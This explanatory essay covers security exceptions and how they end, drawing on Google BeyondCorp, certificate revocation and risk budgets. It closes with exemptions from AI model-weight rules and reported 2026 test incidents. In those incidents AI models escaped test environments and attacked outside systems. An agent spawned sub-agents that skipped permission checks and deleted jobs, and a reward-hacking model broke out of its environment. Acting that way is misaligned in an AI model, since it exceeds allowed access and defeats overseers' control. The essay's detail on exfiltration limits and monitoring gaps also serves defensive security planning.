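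Investigators also look for missing controls after a breach, and at a large company they are likely to find some. If a company has 600 active exceptions, finding one near a breached server may be a coincidence. Investigators have to show that the attackers used the weakness, as the Cyber Safety Review Board could for Microsoft's key.

Even the cause of a single breach can take a long time to establish. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key from a "crash dump", a file saved when a system fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. A researcher compiling the causes of breaches from company announcements during those six months would have recorded an unproven theory as the established cause.

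Undetected breaches are another source of bias. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 because it had paid for better logs and written its own detection rule. An organisation with poor monitoring may have more forgotten exceptions and more intruders, yet report fewer breaches.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing breach rates for systems with and without exceptions would be only a start, because exceptions often go to old machines, which may be easier to attack for other reasons. Suppose attackers breach 4 per cent of old machines and 0.5 per cent of new ones each year, and exceptions have no effect. If 80 per cent of the machines with exceptions are old, their breach rate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.3 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the other machines are old, their rate is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85 per cent. Machines with exceptions would be breached nearly four times as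 often, purely because more of them are old.

The right comparison also depends on the question. A researcher measuring the harm from departing from a rule would compare excepted systems with similar ones that comply. Comparing approved exceptions with similar gaps that nobody approved would show whether the approval process helps. Measuring the harm from forgetting would require comparing exceptions that ended on time with those that outlasted their reason.

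Breaches are rare, so following thousands of servers for years would be slow. Medical researchers often study rare diseases by starting with patients and finding similar healthy people for comparison. A security researcher could do the same with servers. Suppose 40 breached servers include 16 with an expired exception, while 160 unbreached servers of similar age and exposure to the internet include 32. The odds of finding an expired exception are 16 to 24 in the first group and 32 to 128 in the second, so the ratio between them is:

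(16 / 24) ÷ (32 / 128) ≈ 2.7

Because breaches are rare, this would mean that a server with an expired exception was about 2.7 times as likely to be breached as a comparable server without one. With only 40 breaches, the estimate would be very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.6.

Insurers are in a good position to make such comparisons because some of their customers make claims and others don't. Some insurers, like the University of Nebraska's, already have a reason to ask about exceptions. But customers' exception registers would be an unreliable source for this, because a company that keeps no register might report no exceptions even if it has forgotten hundreds. Counting some of the worst-run companies as having no exceptions would make old exceptions look safer than they are. To avoid this, insurers would have to inspect the settings on the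 systems themselves.

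## What makes exceptions end?

An exception is most likely to end when software withdraws it on a set date and the people who relied on it have another way to do their work. An expiry date that is only written on a form often leads to a renewal. Researchers have not properly compared ways of ending exceptions, so most of the evidence comes from single cases. The most informative cases are a university firewall, Google's move to a new office network, and the certificates that identify websites.

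### Access that ends by itself

The simplest remedy is to set the end date in the firewall or login system as well as on the form, so that the access ends without anyone having to remember to remove it.

The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) introduced a tool of this kind in 2006. Its firewall blocks outside connections unless a rule allows them, and many researchers needed to reach their machines from elsewhere. Before then, they sent requests to the IT department, where staff handled each one by hand. *The SFS Summer Research Study at UMBC* (Sherman, Golaszewski and colleagues, 2018) describes this process as slow and error-prone. Staff struggled to track the exceptions and to end them when they expired.

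The new tool, NetAdmin, let researchers open certain common types of connection to machines they controlled, and the firewall changed immediately. They still had to ask the IT department for anything unusual. The tool marked each rule inactive after one year, even if someone was still using it.

However, researchers could renew their own rules in the same tool, so the yearly expiry removed exceptions that people had forgotten but did little about those they merely preferred to keep. Typically fewer than 200 machines were exempt, at a university where more than 15,000 devices connected on any given day. Sherman and colleagues do not give the share of rules that lapsed, so the expiry date may not be the reason so few machines were exempt.

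In 2017 ten students spent four days examining NetAdmin and found 13 potential vulnerabilities. The tool sent commands to the campus firewall with a secret key that allowed any change, although researchers only needed changes for their own machines. It was also written to handle entries of at most 999 bytes in its list of rules. If a user's description made an entry longer than that, the tool treated the rest as a new rule, so the description could hide a rule that opened any machine on campus. The students combined this flaw with another to steal the key on a copy of the network.

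NetAdmin's own server ran an operating system that was no longer supported and had at least 451 known vulnerabilities in its core. The IT department had left it unpatched partly because it feared an update would break the tool, much the same reason as for the finance server. State auditors had been satisfied with the process, but nobody had tested the tool's security in over ten years. The university knew of no attack on it. Still, software that can open a firewall is an attractive target, and an organisation that automates its exceptions must maintain that software.

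The organisation also has to choose what expires. Only the finance server's hold should end automatically. If its firewall restriction also ended on 23 January and the patch failed to install, the server would have neither the patch nor the restriction to protect it.

### Google's long tail

Google's old office network gave any device on it direct access to many internal servers. Under its BeyondCorp programme, Google moved its staff to a restricted network, where a gateway checks the user and the device before allowing a connection.

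*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google first recorded which traffic the new network would block. It then moved the devices that would not be affected, more than half of the total within a year. Google granted exceptions to stay on the old network to people whose programs could not work on the new one. It also temporarily opened gaps in the new network for a few essential services, but only those with a concrete plan to become compliant.

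Six years later, Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) reported in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* that the exceptions had lasted much longer than expected. They included gaps for printers, direct remote logins and the chat servers engineers use in emergencies. These were probably the gaps that had needed a concrete plan, and if so, having a plan did not make them end on time.

Google had too many employees to review each exception by hand, so it let full-time staff grant themselves one by choosing from a list of incompatible tasks. Support teams could ask for new groups to be exempted. After early success, managers lost interest and the difficult cases lacked funding. Google also shut down the analysis that showed which programs needed the old network. The number of exempt users kept growing, with some groups numbering in the thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood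 less and less about why they needed the exceptions.

Google then set up a programme to end them. For each group of users, its staff found the team that supported the group's software, agreed on a replacement and tested it. They announced a date months ahead and moved people over several days. Anyone could opt out until a stated date, but had to describe the work that still needed the old network and, if possible, name an expert who understood it. Google learned from the opt-outs which problems remained.

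All three gaps eventually closed because Google provided an alternative for each. Printing moved to a cloud service, remote logins went through a new gateway, and the chat servers moved to a different part of Google's infrastructure. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that hoping teams will update their systems, which they call the "wait it out" strategy, does not produce large-scale change.

They recommend that exceptions should at least expire unless renewed, and that they could also lapse automatically when nobody uses them. Automatic lapsing rarely disrupts anyone, but it leaves in place every exception still in use, however weak the reason for it. It can also end an exception that is still needed. A program that the finance department runs only for the year-end accounts would look unused by autumn. If an intruder were using an exception, that would count as use and keep it open.

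This account comes from people who worked on the programme, and it does not give the number of exceptions before or after.

### Making renewal harder

An organisation can cap the number of renewals. When an exception reaches the cap, its owner must fix the system, switch it off or ask for a change to the rule. None of the general exception policies described earlier has such a cap. The closest example is the 180-day limit for US defence contractors' open items, which allows no extension.

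A cap works well for ordinary delays. If the finance director has already had two extensions because of her year-end accounts, the accounts are probably no longer the real obstacle. But as the earlier calculation showed, a cap does little about a machine that nobody can patch, unless somebody pays to replace or isolate it.

Another option is to require a more senior approver at each renewal. The head of security might approve the first 30 days, the chief financial officer the next 30 and the chief executive any further extension. The finance director would then have to justify the delay to people whose opinion matters to her and who could pay for a solution. Google's programme worked somewhat like this. Teams that wanted more time had to use an escalation process that led up to the project's sponsor. Many got extensions this way, but large groups whose software had no official support also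 used the process to find a team that would take responsibility for moving them.

This remedy takes up senior managers' time. In the earlier model register with an 80 per cent renewal rate, 64 of the 100 renewal decisions each month are at least the third for that exception. A chief executive who had to decide all 64 would soon be signing them unread. The remedy therefore works best once the register is short, or if only the most dangerous exceptions go to the chief executive.

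An organisation can also give the decision on an exception to someone outside the team that benefits from it, as the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA and as Indiana does with its agencies' requests. The Indiana Office of Technology's policy also requires an agency to submit a new request if the original conditions change substantially.

An outsider loses nothing if the accounts are late, which makes refusing easier but could make the outsider too strict. Outsiders also depend on the requester for information. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the team that supports a program decides who is eligible for an exception to use it. That team knows whether the program needs the old network, although it may want to keep its users happy.

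### Lists that can only shrink, and purges

When a new rule takes effect, an organisation can list everything that already breaks it and refuse to add to the list, so the existing problems can wait without getting bigger. The State Department's exemption for offices it occupied before July 1991 works roughly like this, because no new office can be added. It also has the main weakness of such lists, since nothing forces the department to bring a building it owns up to standard.

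Google initially put new devices on the old network until it had analysed their traffic. In the meantime, people could start using more programs that would fail on the new, restricted network. Google later made the restricted network the default, and people needed a reason to stay off it. This was a big improvement, but the exempt population could keep growing because Google still created new groups of exceptions.

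The number of entries is a poor measure of whether an exception list is shrinking. In one Sigma detection rule, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a maintainer had replaced two named programs with a pattern covering an entire program folder. The rule then had fewer exclusions but ignored more activity. In another case, a maintainer removed one exclusion and added a different one in the same revision, which left the total unchanged. If a list may only shrink, its rules must therefore also forbid broadening or swapping entries.

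A purge is a campaign to review all the old exceptions at once. NASA removed thousands of obsolete waivers this way, and the number of feature switches in Chrome stopped growing only when Google ran a campaign to remove them. Removing exceptions is normally nobody's job, but a purge assigns people to it for a few months.

Purges take a lot of work. Google's programme needed security engineers, support staff, reliability engineers and programme managers, and it still could not give every small group of users proper help. Exceptions also build up again if nothing else changes. In the model register, there would be 216 new ones a year after a purge that removed them all.

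### A budget for risk

All these remedies deal with exceptions one at a time or in batches. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed limiting the total risk instead.

JASON's report on access to military secrets, quoted in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), recommends first deciding how many secret documents the country can tolerate losing each year. The number cannot be zero, because every operation involves some risk. The government should then share as much information as it can within that limit. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON wanted to judge the risk of each transaction. For example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing them a paper copy.

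*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes a system of risk tokens that the three computer scientists worked on at IBM. Each access has a price based on the harm it is expected to cause, and the person requesting it pays in tokens. The organisation limits the total expected harm by limiting how many tokens it issues. Molloy and colleagues added a market where employees could trade tokens, so that the tokens would go to whoever had the most valuable use for them.

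JASON's tokens pay for a single access. For security exceptions, the charge would have to recur, or an old exception would cost nothing to keep. As a hypothetical example, the company could give its departments a total of 100 tokens a month and charge 10 a month for an unpatched server behind a strict firewall, or 40 for one without. The finance department would pay 10 tokens every month until it let the administrator install the patch. Unlike a review, a recurring charge gives the person who benefits from an exception a reason to end it. It also makes managers consider the total across all exceptions.

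Molloy and colleagues used computer simulations to compare their market with a traditional system in which a person's clearance determines what they may read. The traditional system produced more benefit but far more harm, and it more often led to an overall loss. The market also did better than simply handing out tokens in advance. But the researchers had no real data on leaks, and they assumed that estimates of risk were fairly accurate.

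The main weakness of a limit on tokens is that it depends on accurate risk estimates. Molloy and colleagues argue that the limit still bounds the damage if the estimates are inaccurate, but it bounds only the estimated damage. If the estimates are ten times too low, as an estimate for Microsoft's old signing key might well have been, a company will accept ten times as much risk as it intended.

Tokens also create problems. Employees could hoard them or trade them for personal gain, and a foreign intelligence service could pay a spy to acquire them. A department might run out of tokens just before an urgent job.

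A limit on the number of exceptions would be simpler, but people could get around it by combining several exceptions into one, which the power grid's rules already allow.

### Certificates that issuers were slow to revoke

A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certification authorities (CAs) issue certificates, and browser makers decide which CAs to trust. If a CA discovers that a certificate breaks the industry's rules, it must revoke the certificate, usually within days. If the customer hasn't installed a replacement by then, visitors may be unable to use the site.

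Issuers have repeatedly revoked certificates late because their customers were not ready. These delays resemble security exceptions, but nobody has the power to approve them. When the issuer DigiCert faced a revocation deadline, Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert*, an entry in the public database where issuers report incidents. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common standards, sets the rules. Chrome's team left DigiCert to weigh the harm of revoking against the harm of waiting, and expected a further incident report if it waited.

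This is consistent, and an exception for one issuer would encourage others to ask. But it leaves each issuer to decide whether to revoke late, when its paying customers want the delay. The browser makers judge that decision afterwards, and their strongest penalty is to stop trusting the issuer, as they did with Entrust in 2024 after repeated delays. The threat gives every issuer a reason to revoke on time, but the penalty is too drastic for a single late revocation, so an issuer might reasonably expect to keep the browsers' trust after a few.

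Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried to fill this gap in September 2024. *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (Wilson, 2024) suggested that issuers must revoke certificates on time by default and could delay only if the customer explicitly asked and supplied the necessary information. This would have been close to a formal exception process, and would at least have shown who wanted each delay and why.

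Mozilla's later drafts were stricter. They described delay as a last resort, and issuers that delayed repeatedly without good reason risked losing Mozilla's trust. Each issuer would also have had to test its plans every year by revoking 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days.

One issuer objected to this test in *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion on Mozilla's policy mailing list. Its contracts did not allow it to revoke a working certificate just for practice, and changing them for all its customers would take a long time. It also asked why the number was 30 regardless of the issuer's size, and wanted Mozilla to set consequences for the first delay instead. The objection to the test is reasonable, because customers whose certificates were drawn would have had extra work through no fault of their own. But a plan that nobody has tried on real customers may fail when thousands of them need new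 certificates at once.

The policy that took effect on 15 March 2025 clarified expectations on revocation and improved incident reports and planning, according to Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices*. It also promoted automatic issuing of certificates, which makes them quicker to replace. Under Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, issuers had until 1 September 2025 to complete a plan for revoking many certificates at once. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) set similar requirements, including regular tests, and required issuers to state publicly from 1 December 2025 that they had a plan. Version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy, in force since 1 July 2026, keeps a section on revocation but concentrates on making issuers' operations easier to understand and audit, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026).

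Having a revocation plan doesn't guarantee that certificates are revoked on time. The Shanghai issuer SHECA said it was strictly following its mass revocation plan, but it reported a delay affecting 6,920 certificates, 1,391 of them still valid at the time of the report, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *SHECA*. The delay might have been longer without the plan, but we can't tell from one case.

Automatic replacement is probably the most promising of these measures, for the same reason that Google's replacements worked. A customer whose server can fetch a new certificate by itself has little reason to ask for a delay.

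### What to review first

An exception's age is a poor guide to how much an attacker could do with it, though many reviewers with a long register and little time would start with the oldest ones.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a better order for exclusions in detection rules. Besides how easily an attacker's program could match each file name or folder path, they classified how much each one covers:

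| | One particular file | A whole folder or other broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs no special rights | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| An attacker needs special rights | 18.4% | 13.3% |

One proposal is to start with the 12.3 per cent of entries (about 656) that are broad and easy to match. It would leave alone the 18.4 per cent that cover one protected file, on the grounds that these are good engineering.

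Two of the exclusions described earlier show the difference. A review by age would reach the taskhostw.exe exclusion before the newer and much broader "Program Files" one. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would not review the taskhostw.exe exclusion at all, because taskhostw.exe is a single protected file.

Their method covers how easily an attacker could use an exclusion, but not how much damage would follow. A company reviewing its exception register should consider both. Suppose it has excused an office printer from patches for six years, and last month let 300 contractors log in to the payroll system with only a password. The payroll exception is new and nobody has forgotten it, but the reviewer should look at it first because it is broader, easier to exploit and far more harmful.

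To rank exceptions this way, the reviewer needs to know which people and machines each one covers and what they can reach through it, so the register should record this from the start. Age still helps the reviewer find obsolete exceptions that the company can delete quickly, but deleting them tidies the register more than it reduces risk.

### The case against forced expiry

A timer can end an exception before the work is finished. If the accounts are late and the hold on the finance server expires, the patching tool could restart the server while an accountant is using it. In a hospital or a power station, a sudden loss of access could be more dangerous than leaving the exception in place.

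Google moved the easy cases to BeyondCorp first and exempted the hard ones. BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8 per cent of the problems that Google's technical support handled, and later for 0.3 per cent. These figures suggest that an organisation can enforce a large change without much disruption, but because the hard cases were exempt, they are little evidence of what happens when hard exceptions end.

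Google could also rehearse with software that blocked the forbidden traffic on a user's own computer, where the block was quick to switch off if something failed. The imaginary company could do something similar by withdrawing an exception for an hour on a quiet morning some weeks before it is due to end, with the administrator standing by. If anything stopped working, the company would know what still depended on the exception.

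Forced expiry can also drive people to hidden workarounds. JASON found that some military users avoided the classification system because it was too restrictive. They treated drone images from Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised measures. Others under-classified documents to make them easier to carry between meetings. An exception that is forced to expire might likewise disappear from the register while the same departure from policy continues somewhere less visible. The security team should therefore scan the systems themselves before concluding that a shorter register means fewer departures.

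Forced expiry can also turn renewal into a routine. If the company cuts every term from a year to a month, the head of security gets up to 12 times as many requests, mostly with the same reasons as before. He may stop reading them, as reviewers of long lists of access rights seem to. A short term makes sense when the situation could realistically change before it ends, but monthly renewal adds nothing for an obsolete machine awaiting replacement in next year's budget.

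These objections are mostly about exceptions that expire without warning or without an alternative. They are weaker against a system that warns the owner early, allows one short, recorded emergency extension, and cuts off access only once a replacement works. But a replacement may never arrive, and then somebody has to choose between stopping the work and changing the rule.

### When the rule should change

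An organisation should consider changing a rule when the reason for an exception has no foreseeable end, many systems need the same exception, and reviewers keep reaching the same decision. Further reviews then produce paperwork but no new judgement. FERC reached a similar conclusion about grid equipment that cannot meet certain requirements.

The danger is that relabelling removes the exception but changes nothing else. This may have happened with many power grid exceptions in 2016.

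A decision at Google is harder to classify. During the pandemic, employees could not reach the old office network from home, so many teams with exceptions began to use the company's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to its internal systems. Google adapted the VPN's rules to their work, then withdrew their access to the old network even in the office. But the VPN still trusted devices because of the network they were on, a practice BeyondCorp was supposed to end.

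This reduced what the exempt teams could reach, so it was more than relabelling. The VPN's rules allowed only certain traffic, each necessary connection had a known owner, and nobody could come to depend on the old network by accident. Gonçalves and colleagues call the VPN a "compromise", and in 2023 Google still intended to move the remaining users to something better.

An honest change to a rule includes a requirement that somebody could fail to meet. For example, if the new rule requires unsupported servers to be isolated, monitored and replaced within three years, an auditor can find a server that breaks it. A rule that puts those servers on an "extended maintenance schedule" with no limit has no such requirement, so no server can break it.

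Whoever is responsible for a rule should make any change to it openly and for everyone in the same position. An issuer that thinks the deadline for revoking certificates is too short can ask the CA/Browser Forum to vote on a longer one. Other issuers and the browser makers can then argue against it, which they cannot do when the issuer just revokes late.

The company should keep counting the affected systems too. If a new rule removes 40 unpatched servers from the exception register, the next report to managers should still count them. The new rule should cover only the servers the company already has. Otherwise a department could buy another obsolete machine next year, and the machine would comply from the first day.

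## How would exemptions from model-weight rules work for AI researchers?

An AI developer could grant and end these exemptions much as the imaginary company does for its finance server. The major difference is that ending an exemption removes the researchers' access to the weights but doesn't disable copies already made, so the developer has to control what leaves its systems while the exemption lasts.

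### What the rules restrict

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Developers therefore limit who can open the weights, from which machines, and where the weights can be sent.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists ten security measures in its February 2026 Risk Report. A second employee must approve each request for access to weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, and those with privileged cloud accounts must log in again with them every hour. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, and employees' devices run only approved software. Technical controls stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so copying a model of several terabytes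 takes longer and is easier to notice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also names *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a set of proposals by the research organisation RAND, as guidance to follow where appropriate.

Temporary access to weights can be part of the normal rules. Anthropic's (2026) policy page still includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to replace permanent high-level access with temporary access, which an employee would have to justify and a colleague would have to approve. A researcher who got two hours of access this way would be following the rules. She would need an exception to keep the access permanently, work without a colleague's approval, run unapproved software or copy the files to another system.

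### Why research strains them

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. They may read thousands of internal values, change a few and run the model again, often with software they wrote that day. This makes a list of approved programs much less suitable for them than for an accountant.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, so each experiment can create another large file to protect. Debugging is less predictable, because a training run can fail at night and an engineer may need to open the damaged files while the usual approver is asleep.

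Some safety research needs all of this. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The experiment helped Anthropic understand how cheating in training leads to worse behaviour, but it also produced weights that would be more dangerous to lose than the original ones.

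Many researchers don't need the weight files themselves. A tool can run their analysis on the machine that holds the weights and return only the measurements. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools like this, without direct access to weights. But new research often needs something the tool's builders did not foresee, and then the researchers will ask for an exception.

### What Anthropic discloses about exceptions

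Anthropic's February list does not give the number of exceptions to its weight rules, how long they last or who grants them. Anthropic also removed some details about second-person approval from the public version for safety reasons.

The August 2026 Risk Report also lists ten controls. Anthropic removed caveats about six of them without saying which six, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A caveat could describe an exception or only a technical limitation, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team is exempt.

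Publishing a full list of exceptions would help a thief choose a target, but totals would reveal much less. FERC requires anonymous national figures from the power grid, and a developer could likewise publish how many exceptions to its model-weight rules it has, how many it has renewed and how old the oldest is.

Anthropic has disclosed some exceptions to related rules. Its 2025 policy requires filters and automatic checks on its fine-tuning products, but allows them to be switched off in "a very limited number of use cases". Anthropic negotiates these individually, and only for extremely low-risk work involving its own staff. In February 2026 an AI system monitored a sample of Claude's coding work for more than 90 per cent of employees. According to Anthropic, a "fairly small minority" had opted out, for example because they worked with customer data that the monitor could not yet keep private.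 That reason could disappear when the monitor improves, but Anthropic gives no date for ending the opt-outs.

The 2025 policy also allowed Anthropic to postpone its stricter safeguards if it could not introduce them at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that provided the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two officials had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights.

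This was a demanding test for a compensating control, but the interim measures had no time limit and could last until the permanent safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### A change for everyone

In May 2025 Anthropic changed a rule about insiders, which is different from exempting a team from the rule. The rule was part of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic uses for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as bioweapons. Under that standard, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights.

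Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. About a week later, it announced its first ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Even a junior researcher who knows nothing about hacking would qualify. So the standard does not require protection against theft by the people most likely to ask for an exemption. Anthropic still applies controls to them, including the second approver, but it does not claim that those controls would stop them.

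Anthropic argued that the relevant weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not significantly change the risk. Its other main concern was AI systems that automate AI research, where the danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

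A weakness in the argument about numbers is that one thief could give thousands of people an unguarded model by publishing the weights. Anthropic may have considered that unlikely, but it does not discuss the possibility in its explanation of the change.

In 2025 Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. By February 2026 its stated reason was that this protection would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the 2025 reason would lapse when a more dangerous model arrives, while the 2026 reason would lapse only when Anthropic improves its security.

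If five researchers were exempted from a rule, a reviewer could ask when they would return to it. After a change of scope, nobody stands out as overdue, as with Microsoft's ageing keys. However, the change was public, needed board approval, and was explained in Anthropic's changelog, whereas exemptions for individual teams usually stay internal.

The blogger thezvi (2026) accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer must sometimes loosen its rules, but argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher when the change responds to a pending event.

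### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI models under test had reached other organisations' systems. These incidents concerned internet access rather than researchers' access to weights, but they are relevant to exemptions because in each one somebody had deliberately relaxed one control while relying on another.

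The relaxed control was the model's safeguards against hacking. Evaluators reduce these on purpose, since a model that refuses every request cannot show how dangerous it would be without them. This makes the test environment more important. How the models got internet access varied:

| Incident | How the models got internet access | Approved exception, leftover or error? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic incidents, disclosed in July | An outside evaluator's environment was open by mistake | Error |
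| AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 | The testers provided it | Approved access, unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI's evaluations and the AI company Hugging Face | The models exploited a software flaw nobody knew about | None of the three: a break-out |

Anthropic says it needed several layers of protection but had relied largely on the environment's configuration. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An expiry date would not have helped, because nobody knew the access existed.

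In the AISI test, the model was meant to have internet access but not to use it against real people and organisations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model did so. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an exception that allowed more than it should have. A shorter period of access would have meant fewer runs, but the problem was what the model could reach during each run.

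OpenAI's case is the hardest to classify. OpenAI says its models were operating with reduced safeguards and gained internet access through flaws in shared infrastructure. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the flaw that let them out as previously unknown, so it can't have accepted that risk. But its AI agents had used the same software in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI may have decided to carry on despite those signs, but there is no evidence that anyone recorded such a decision as an exception.

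### Two departures that nobody was watching

The clearest example of a leftover setting comes from a different incident in Anthropic's August Risk Report. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared.

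Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The public accounts do not explain why the monitoring did not cover the employee. The reason may have been an approved opt-out or a gap in coverage.

In a longer departure, the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons were off for contractors who rated the model's answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, much like the silenced alarm on the finance server.

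Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. That is reassuring, but less so than if the filters had been on. It is unclear whether someone had approved the setting as a temporary exception or had configured it wrongly.

### Why an end date does less

If nobody attacks a finance server before the administrator installs a missing patch, the danger from that flaw is over. Ending an exemption from model-weight rules also stops new theft through it, but a thief who copied the weights on the third day of a 14-day exemption can still use them years later.

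Microsoft could cancel its stolen signing key, but a developer cannot switch off a stolen model, because the thief can run it on computers the developer doesn't control. The copy remains as capable as when it was stolen, though it may become less valuable as better models appear.

Closing a weight exemption therefore takes more than withdrawing the login. Researchers may have saved a copy of the weights on another server or created fine-tuned versions, and a backup system may have copied both. Somebody has to find these files and either delete them or place them under the normal rules, but the search covers only the systems that the developer can inspect.

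### Fourteen days at ten megabits a second

A limit on transfer speed can make a short exemption much safer than a long one. In an invented example, a developer's network limits data leaving its research systems to 10 megabits a second. The model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 million megabits, so copying all of them out would take at least 18 days.

At the full 10 megabits per second, about 1.5 terabytes could leave in 14 days, which is three quarters of the 2-terabyte model. One renewal raises the total to about 3 terabytes over 28 days, and a thief would have the whole model after 18.5 days. The renewal therefore makes a complete theft possible, though it may look like a routine extension to the person who approves it.

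The highest speed at which the whole model could not leave before the exemption ends depends on the length of the exemption:

| Total length, including renewals | Speed needed to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 13.2 megabits a second |
| 28 days | 6.6 megabits a second |
| Six months | 1.0 megabit a second |
| One year | 0.5 megabits a second |

If a developer sets its speed limit for a two-week exemption and then renews the exemption for a year, it would need to make the limit about 26 times as strict to keep the same protection.

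The calculation also depends on whether the limit applies to the whole research system or to each person. If five researchers each have 10 megabits a second, a thief using all five connections could copy out the model in under four days. The thief might also accept a compressed copy. If rounding the weights halved the file size, the original 14 days would be more than enough.

A limit on the total amount of data exported would avoid some of these problems. The developer could let the project export 100 gigabytes, which is 5 per cent of the model, and not reset the count when it renews the exemption. The limit would have to cover all five researchers together and anyone else exempted for the same model. Otherwise, people with separate exemptions could between them export the whole model, even if each exported only a harmless amount.

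A constant transfer at full speed for two weeks should attract attention, which is one reason Anthropic gives for limiting transfer speed. But the limit protects only the route it covers, so it does not stop a researcher from carrying away a disk.

### A request from five researchers

Suppose five interpretability researchers at this developer want to know why the model sometimes hides its mistakes. They ask for two weeks of direct access to the weights. They also ask to run their own software without waiting for approval, and to skip the second approver because they expect to open the files dozens of times a day.

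The head of security should first ask which parts of the request the researchers need. They need to read the weights and run new software, but they probably don't need to take the weights anywhere. The developer could give them an isolated group of machines that holds one copy of the model and has no internet access. The researchers could run any software there, and only results within the 100-gigabyte total could leave. This would give them another way to do their work, and providing such an alternative eventually closed the gaps at Google.

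The second approver is harder to replace. Dozens of requests a day could make the approver careless. Anthropic found that employees reviewing commands written by Claude were poor at catching even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because hardly any of the commands they saw were malicious. A colleague could instead approve one session each morning, and a second person could check every export of data, so that they make fewer decisions and give each one more attention.

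The exemption should name the five researchers and any AI agents that will work for them. If each researcher runs 20 agents, 105 users may have access to the weights. In its own security work, Anthropic has reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

Before the exemption starts, somebody should test that the machines meant to be isolated actually are, as Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to do before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants the model itself to look for ways out first, under close supervision, and that check would suit weight exemptions too.

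The login system should end the researchers' access after 14 days, but the network restrictions and monitoring should stay until somebody has accounted for every copy of the weights. If the cutoff would interrupt an experiment, the researchers could save their work on the isolated machines and ask for one short extension. Someone more senior, with no responsibility for the research or the model's release, should decide. The request should include how much data has left the isolated machines and how much work remains.

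The approver can also decide in advance what would end the exemption early. For example, access could stop if monitoring fails for more than an hour, or if anyone tries to send out a file larger than the agreed results.

If a second team asks for the same arrangement a month later, the developer should consider changing the rule and offering the isolated machines as a standard service.

### What delay costs

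Refusing the five researchers can be unsafe if the model is already in public use, because any fault they would have found continues to affect people while they wait. If the developer holds back the model until they finish, the main cost of waiting is the developer's lost sales.

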